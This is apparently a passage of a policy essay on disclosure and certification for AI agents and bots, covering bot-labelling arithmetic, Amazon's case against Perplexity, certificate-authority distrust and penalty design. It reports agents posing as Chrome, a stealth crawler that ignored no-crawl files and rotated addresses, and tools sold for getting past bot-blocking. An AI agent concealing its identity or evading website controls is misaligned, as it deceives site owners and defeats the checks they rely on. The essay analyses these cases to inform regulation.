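Suppose 30 of every 100 accounts are bots and half of those bots say they are bots. Of the 85 unlabelled accounts, 15 (18%) are bots. If 95% of the bots disclose, 2% of the unlabelled accounts are bots.

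The true share of bots is hard to establish. The California committee cites Meta's estimate that about 3% of its accounts were fake in late 2024, and estimates for Twitter in 2022 ranging from 25% to 68%. The table shows how much this matters.

| Share of bots that disclose | If 3% of accounts are bots | If 30% are | If 68% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 18% | 52% |
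| 80% | 0.6% | 8% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

When some bots label themselves, an unlabelled account is less likely to be a bot. Labels can still leave people worse off, because someone who knows about the law may assume that every bot obeys it. Suppose a shopper gains $10 by following a stranger's advice if the stranger is a person, and loses $100 if it is a bot posing as one. With no labels and 30% bots, following the advice loses $23 on average, so a sensible shopper ignores it. If half the bots disclose, following unlabelled advice still loses about $9 on average. A shopper who takes a missing label as proof of a human will follow the advice anyway, and would have been better off without the law. In this example, trusting unlabelled accounts makes sense only once about 77% of bots disclose.

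The bots that remain unlabelled are also likely to be the worst ones. Suppose fraudsters run three of the 30 bots and law-abiding firms run the other 27. Before the law, three in 100 accounts are fraudulent bots. Once the firms label their bots, three of the 73 unlabelled accounts are fraudulent bots, or about 4%. The law has slightly raised the risk of fraud among unlabelled accounts while giving people a reason to be less wary of them.

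People therefore come to treat a missing label as a sign that they are dealing with a human. Omitting the label takes no effort, and the omission becomes more valuable to a fraudster as more of the honest bots disclose what they are.

The California committee accepts that bad actors probably won't disclose, but argues that people who keep meeting labelled bots will learn how common bots are and become more careful with everyone. That is plausible, and the experiments on sales calls and cooperation don't settle it, because they measured how people treat a partner they know to be a bot. To test it, researchers would have to show people a mix of labelled and unlabelled accounts and ask how likely the unlabelled ones are to be human. In the meantime, public campaigns could help by telling people what share of bots disclose.

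### What agents do in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented default of telling users or third parties that the agent is an AI. Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally leave disclosure to their customers.

The agents also vary in how they identify themselves to websites:

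- Seven publish a stable user-agent string and the network addresses they use, so that a website can check them.
- Six use strings like those of the Chrome browser, which makes their traffic look like a person's.
- One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically.

Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past bot-blocking systems and browses "like a human". Concealment is therefore a selling point, as the condition qF ≥ L would predict when websites block the agents they recognise and nobody penalises those they don't.

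Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some of the 21 with no documented policy may still disclose that they are bots when they talk to someone. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said there are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web. An agent that looks like Chrome may therefore break a website's terms without breaking any common technical rule.

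### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The dispute over Perplexity's Comet browser shows how little the law now helps a shop that wants agents to identify themselves. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused the company of concealing Comet's activity by identifying the browser as Google Chrome. Amazon had told Perplexity in August that all agents in its store must act transparently. According to Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon was threatening users' choice and their right to have an assistant act for them.

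No bot-disclosure statute fitted the complaint, so Amazon relied on the federal anti-hacking law and a similar Californian one, which forbid accessing a computer without permission. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) explains why those claims failed at the preliminary stage. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The appeals court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and using the assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping with the access.

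The court placed Perplexity's refusal to identify the assistant "at the core of the dispute" but did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. The companies still disagree over whether Perplexity knowingly changed Comet's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

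Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, August), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

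Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

Amazon can evidently recognise some agents that don't identify themselves, so q isn't zero for a company of its size. But its employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and a small coffee shop could not afford that work. Contract law also has a drawback as a penalty, because the shop's terms most clearly bind its customers, who may not know how an agent identifies itself.

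Perplexity's complaint about choice has some merit, because Amazon sells its own shopping assistant and could use labels to keep out rivals. Operators have little reason to label their agents truthfully if they expect the agents to be blocked as a result. The protected access that Zhang and Xu propose for certified agents would reduce L, but operators of unsafe agents would then want the certificate too.

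### Free speech, label fatigue and privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the California committee that requiring every bot to disclose that it is a bot would violate the First Amendment. It accepted that a law could target deceptive or malicious bots, but argued that a general rule serves no significant interest. Some chatbots only deliver answers a person wrote in advance, and a label forces that person to add words to their speech.

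The committee replied that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements because they burden speech less than other restrictions. A labelled bot can still discuss any subject. The committee also distinguished scripted bots from ones built on machine learning, whose programmers don't choose the words. It drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology loosens the connection between a person's choices and a system's output.

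That distinction won't always be easy to apply. The committee quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who point out that someone may carefully shape a model to express their own views. A small political group that did so would have a better claim to protection than the coffee shop would for Anna. California's 2019 law avoids much of this difficulty by covering only deception about sales and votes, which is also why it covers so little. AB 410's exemption for bots under human oversight was a compromise, but it would have let an operator avoid the label by having someone glance at each message.

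Another objection is that people will stop noticing labels. Someone who deals with 20 bots a day would see about 7,300 notices a year and would probably read few of them. Requiring labels only on bots that could pass for human, as Maine does, removes some unnecessary notices. The problem doesn't arise when software reads a machine-readable label.

Once nearly every website used encryption, Google could plan to drop the padlock and warn only about unencrypted sites. The same approach won't work for bots, because a browser can detect missing encryption but can't tell whether an unlabelled account should have had a label. Someone would have to detect the hidden bots first, which raises privacy concerns. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unlabelled bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans, and that 300 of 1,000 accounts are bots. If half the bots disclose, the detector works tolerably well, flagging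 135 bots and 35 people. If 95% disclose, only 15 unlabelled bots remain, and the detector flags about 14 of them and the same 35 people, so more than 70% of the accounts it flags belong to humans.

People mistaken for bots might have to show identity documents to keep their accounts, a serious problem for anyone with good reason to post anonymously. A law can reduce this danger by placing the duty to disclose on bot operators and requiring proof that an account is a bot before anyone restricts it. A platform could also ask all users to prove they are human, perhaps through an intermediary that keeps their names confidential. But that proof would be valuable to operators who want their bots to pass as human, and people could sell theirs.

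## Withdrawing a mark and punishing its misuse

Selling a proof of humanity, like carrying an undeserved conduct mark, is profitable unless somebody can take the mark away or make the cheat pay. Four kinds of law can do this:

| Legal tool | Who can act | What a cheat can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Certification-mark law | The mark's owner, or customs officers for imports | Use of the symbol, and sometimes the goods |
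| Contract | The certifier | The mark, and sales until it fixes the fault |
| Consumer-protection law | Regulators such as the FTC and the European Commission | Money, from TRUSTe's $200,000 to X's €120 million |
| Criminal law on fraud | Public prosecutors | Liberty, and the proceeds of the fraud |

### Duties of the mark's owner

In the United States, a certification mark is a type of trademark that its owner lets other firms use to show that they meet its standards. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance, *Certification mark applications*, an owner must submit those standards before it can register a mark already in use. It must also declare that it controls how others use the mark and that it doesn't make or sell the certified goods itself.

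Under the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, anyone who believes the registration harms them can ask for its cancellation if the owner breaks either rule, refuses to certify somebody who meets the standard, or lets firms use the mark for anything except certification. The FTC can apply too. An AI company therefore couldn't keep a registered certification mark for shopping agents if it sold one of the certified agents. But the ban on selling certified products doesn't cover advising applicants, testing their agents or arranging their insurance, which create AIUC's conflicts of interest.

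Judge Michel ruled in *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (1990) that a mark's owner need only take reasonable steps to keep the public from being misled, not control the mark perfectly. A maker of plastic fittings had tried to cancel two of UL's registrations, partly because a competitor had sold pipe with counterfeit UL marks. UL had about 500 inspectors, who in 1987 made some 438,000 inspections at 38,900 factories. That is about 11 per factory, but only one for every 20,000 labels UL issued. UL also responded to the counterfeits by having its staff inspect all of the competitor's pipe. An owner that certified agents and never checked them again would have a much weaker defence.

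UL's contracts gave it a faster remedy than a lawsuit. Manufacturers had to let its inspectors in and either correct a faulty product or remove the mark. An inspector who found a fault could stop shipments until the manufacturer fixed it, and UL didn't need to prove that anyone had lied. But a contract binds only firms that signed it, and a firm that never deserved the mark loses little when the certifier takes it back. Removal ends the firm's gain from the mark but doesn't increase F, the penalty in the stay-out condition.

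Trademark law can also deal with a genuine mark on the wrong product. In January 2017 an importer brought nearly 60,000 butane canisters bearing a UL mark into the United States. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that UL certifies each model separately and had not certified that one. The importer lost in court. An operator that certifies one agent and displays the mark on another would be doing much the same thing, but officials can stop canisters at a port, while an order from a foreign agent doesn't have to pass through one.

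Competitors have a harder time in court. Board-Tech tested UL-certified light switches made by its rival Eaton, concluded that they didn't meet UL's standard, and sued Eaton for false advertising. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the mark signified only that UL had certified the switches and continued to do so. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks the FTC would probably disagree and expect Eaton to show that its switches met the standard. Under the court's approach, an operator that caught a rival's certified agent making unapproved purchases would have to persuade the certifier, which the rival had paid, or a regulator to act.

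### Seven years of false organic grain

Prosecution can bring far heavier penalties, but a seller may profit from a false mark for years before prosecutors act. From 2010 to 2017 Randy Constant, a Missouri businessman, sold ordinary grain as certified organic, mostly as feed for chickens and cattle. *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, reports sales of more than $142 million, with over 90% of the grain falsely marketed. In 2016 Constant's sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States.

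Constant had certified organic fields and told customers that the grain came from them. Some came from other growers, some came from certified fields sprayed with unauthorised chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and ordinary grain. An operator could cheat similarly by sending an uncertified agent's orders under a certified agent's key.

In August 2019 a judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison, about half the 20-year maximum reported by KTTN, a Missouri news outlet. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied the grain received between 3 and 24 months, and each had to forfeit $1 million. Constant had to forfeit about $128 million, or 90% of the sales. That is far more than the extra profit from the organic label, because it includes what the grain would have sold for as ordinary feed. Taking back only the extra profit would be a poor deterrent, since a cheat who expects to escape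 nine times out of ten would still profit on average.

A forfeiture order doesn't guarantee that the money can be collected, and Constant had spent some of the proceeds on more than 20 trips to Las Vegas. Forfeiture also doesn't compensate competitors. The judge said that honest organic farmers couldn't match the low prices of Constant's brokerage, according to Arab News' *Leader of biggest US organic food fraud gets 10-year jail term*.

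### Browser makers and certificate authorities

Browser makers can stop accepting an organisation's certificates without going to court. A browser connecting to a bank's website must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank's web address. To do this, it relies on a certificate from a **certificate authority**, an organisation that is supposed to have verified the match. Each browser has a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. Browser makers earn nothing from issuing the certificates, so they lose no fees by removing an authority from the list.

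In 2011 attackers obtained false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons. First, DigiNotar had discovered some of the false certificates six weeks earlier and hadn't told Mozilla, even though some were for one of Mozilla's own sites. Second, DigiNotar had confirmed more than 200 false certificates, but the attackers had issued others without proper logging, so nobody knew the total. Third, people had reported seeing the false certificates in use. Microsoft also removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted authorities, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

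Earlier that year another authority, Comodo, had issued bad certificates but contained the problem and reported it at once. Mozilla blocked only those certificates. Treating the two companies differently gives authorities a reason to admit their mistakes.

At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued for government websites. These came from a separate system, which the government's security team thought was safe. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption within days.

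Removal is a severe penalty because it makes all of an authority's certificates useless in that browser, including the good ones. A careless authority therefore risks its whole business, which is usually worth much more than the savings from skipping a check. But its honest customers must replace their certificates too.

#### Symantec and the public logs

From January 2015, Google's Chrome required certificate authorities to record one class of certificate in publicly searchable logs. That September, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced that the logs contained a record of a google.com certificate that Google had never requested. Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued it. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found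 several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". The search was easy because the owner of a web address knows which certificates it has ordered.

In January 2017, a post in a public newsgroup drew attention to further questionable certificates from Symantec. Google's investigation began with 127 certificates and ended with an estimate of 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates*. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security deficiencies at those organisations. Symantec objected strongly to Google's action, CircleID (2017) reported.

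Symantec ran several large brands, and Google gave their customers time to switch. Starting in about April 2018, Chrome was to reject certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it was to reject nearly all the rest. Symantec chose to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it. The timetable kept many websites from failing suddenly, but for 21 months after the newsgroup post it left users relying on a system Google distrusted.

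Chrome and Mozilla later took a milder approach with another authority, Entrust, and rejected only certificates issued after November 2024. This protects existing customers completely, but it works only if the old certificates are sound or will soon expire.

Public logs expose errors only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the IP address of a Cloudflare service. According to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare learned of them from other people and had no evidence that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare runs such logs itself, but it admitted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* that its alerts had not covered certificates for IP addresses.

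A public log of agent certificates could list each agent's operator, version, certifier and expiry date, so an operator could spot a certificate that someone else had obtained in its name. If the log included the examiners' reports, anyone could check them for copied text like that in the Delve files. But nobody could tell from the log that a certified agent buys things without approval. Someone would have to observe the agent doing it, whereas Google needed only its own records to recognise a false certificate for google.com.

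### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of "verified bots", which were supposed to identify themselves and obey websites' instructions. Corral, Singhal and colleagues set out the evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had blocked both of its declared bots. Cloudflare's staff then bought new web addresses that no search engine had indexed, and put up a standard file telling all bots to stay away. When they asked Perplexity what was on these sites, it answered in detail.

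Corral and colleagues also traced 3 to 6 million requests a day to an undeclared bot that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser and changed its network address when sites blocked it. Perplexity's declared bot made 20 to 25 million requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT read the file and stopped crawling.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, an outside service it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also said that its assistant fetches a page only when a user asks a question, which it regards as different from crawling the web to build a database (TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*). A Perplexity spokesman called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said the screenshots in it showed that Perplexity had accessed no content, according to CyberScoop.

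Perplexity's reply may undermine the traffic figures, since outsiders can't check which company sent each request. The test sites are better evidence, because if Perplexity's answers did describe pages that no search engine had indexed, Perplexity or a service acting for it must have read them. Whether a user prompted the visit affects whether robots.txt should apply, but it doesn't justify disguising the visitor.

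Cloudflare is a less neutral judge than Mozilla was, because it sells tools for blocking bots and Perplexity was one of its customers. It also investigated and decided the case and carried out the penalty itself. But the penalty was quick and reached many websites at once, because Cloudflare added the disguised bot to a blocking rule available to all its customers. The penalty doesn't seem to have settled the matter, since Amazon accused Perplexity later that year of disguising its Comet browser, an accusation Perplexity also disputes.

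### When moderate fines produce the most fraud

*On Fraud and Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Arguedas and Blanco, 2014) presents a model in which fraud doesn't fall steadily as fines rise. Firms sell either an ordinary product or a better one that costs an extra h to make, and buyers can't tell the difference even after using it. A firm with the better product can pay for certification or just tell buyers about it. A firm with the ordinary product can lie, and then faces an expected fine of qF on each unit sold.

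If the expected fine, qF, is greater than h, lying costs more than making the better product, so nobody lies. Buyers believe uncertified claims, and firms have no reason to pay a certifier. If qF is less than h, every seller of the ordinary product would like to lie. Buyers know this and ignore uncertified claims, so firms gain nothing by lying, and those with the better product get certified. Fraud can persist only when qF equals h, because firms then do equally well by lying or by making the better product, and buyers partly believe them. If people are unsure how large the expected fine is, fraud can persist over a range of values around that point.

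In the model, the extra amount that buyers would pay for the better product ranges from 0 to 1. The table uses h = 0.3 and a certification cost of 0.2. In its middle row, nobody certifies and 90% of claims are true, which is one of several possible outcomes.

| Expected fine | Claims that buyers believe | Buyers who get the better product | Average net benefit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Certified ones only | 50% | 0.125 |
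| Equal to 0.3 | All, but with some doubt | 60% | 0.200 |
| Above 0.3 | All | 70% | 0.245 |

Raising the fine from low to moderate can therefore create fraud where there was none. Buyers are still better off on average in this example, because firms save the cost of certification and more of them make the better product. Arguedas and Blanco conclude that widespread certification may be a sign of distrust more than of good conduct, and question whether governments should subsidise it.

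In Arguedas and Blanco's model, the absence of fraud at low fines depends on buyers being very sceptical, but they cite a 2009 survey in which almost half of EU consumers said they trusted producers' environmental claims. They also assume that nobody can fake certification, so all the fraud in their model is in uncertified claims. That assumption matters most when fines are low, because buyers then believe only certificates. This makes a certificate very valuable, and the same weak fines may be all that protects it from forgery.

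### Operators who can't pay and agents that come back

A large fine doesn't deter an operator with no money. In the earlier example, faking the mark cost $5,000, the chance of detection was 10%, and a $500,000 penalty deterred faking until the mark was worth about $61,000. If the operator has only $50,000 to lose, that limit falls to about $11,000, well below the $30,000 it costs to comply. If the operator is in a country where no one can collect a fine, the limit is under $6,000.

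An operator can also abandon an agent that has lost its mark and launch the same software under another name. A certifier could keep a record of the people behind each agent, but operators could use front companies to stay off it, and these are easy to set up, as the GAO's fake Energy Star manufacturers showed.

#### Bonds

A **bond** is money that an operator deposits before it receives the mark and forfeits if it cheats. The scheme already holds the money, so it can collect the penalty wherever the operator is. An operator that takes a new name must deposit another bond.

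If a mark is worth $200,000 for a year, misuse has a 10% chance of being detected, and there is no other penalty, the bond would have to be about $1.17 million to deter cheating. At 5% interest, that would cost every firm with the mark about $58,000 a year. After this and compliance costs, a careful firm would keep about $112,000 of the mark's value, compared with $170,000 under a fine large enough to have the same effect. Many small firms couldn't raise the deposit, though compulsory insurance might spare them from tying up so much cash. The certifier shouldn't keep forfeited bonds, because it would then profit from condemning honest operators.

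The case for bonds rests on this kind of arithmetic. Mittal suggested deposits for agent markets, as did Xiong and colleagues, but these are only proposals.

#### Penalties tied to revenue

A fixed fine becomes too small to deter misuse as the mark becomes more valuable, so the fine should grow with the mark's value, V. If the chance of detection is 10%, a fine of nine times V is enough. Regulators can't observe V directly, so they would probably base the fine on turnover. If the mark is worth 1% of a company's turnover, the fine has to be 9% of turnover. The EU caps fines for large companies that break its rule on disclosing bots at 3%, which would be enough only if the chance of detection were at least 25%.

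Basing the fine on turnover works badly for a start-up that owes half its sales to the mark, because the fine would have to be four and a half times its annual turnover, which it couldn't pay. The forfeiture in Constant's case was tied to revenue and very large, but we can't tell from one prosecution how many other people it deterred. In April 2023, some years after Constant was sentenced, Mark Haines of Iowa pleaded guilty to selling grain grown from prohibited treated seed as organic, and received 33 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*).

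#### Rewards for whistleblowers

Outsiders, such as the newsgroup poster in Symantec's case and Cloudflare's customers in Perplexity's, helped start several of these investigations. But they can't see an operator's servers. Some employees can, and a reward could persuade them to report a fake. With a $500,000 penalty, deterring an operator from faking a mark worth $200,000 takes a 28% chance of detection. If the chance is otherwise 10%, ten employees who know about the fake would raise it to 28% if each independently had a just over 2% chance of reporting it.

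The reward has to compete with what people earn by keeping quiet. The three Nebraska farmers knew that Constant was selling their grain as organic, and together they received more than $10 million. A tenth of Constant's forfeiture would have paid an informant about $12.8 million, if the government could collect it. A small operator may have no employees to report it. Rewards also attract false accusations, so someone other than the accuser has to establish the facts before an operator loses its mark.

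#### Short expiry

Withdrawing a certificate protects a shop only if the shop's software receives notice of it, whereas expiry needs no notice because the date is written into the certificate. Google proposed limiting new Symantec certificates to nine months to reduce the harm from any further errors. The final plan allowed 13 months for certificates that relied on Symantec's old checks. Expiry also makes it easier to drop a widely held mark, because the scheme can refuse renewals and let existing certificates run out.

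Frequent renewal can also deter cheats. If the $200,000 mark must be renewed every quarter, each certificate is worth $50,000. With a 10% chance of detection at every renewal, a cheat can expect $45,000 from the next certificate, less than the expected penalty of $50,000. The same penalty was too small to deter cheating when a certificate lasted a year.

This works only if each renewal includes a new examination that gives another chance to catch the fake, which TRUSTe did not provide when it missed reviews. Repeating a test that the agent has learned to recognise wouldn't help. Quarterly examinations also cost honest operators more, so they make more sense for an agent that handles savings than for one that reorders printer paper.
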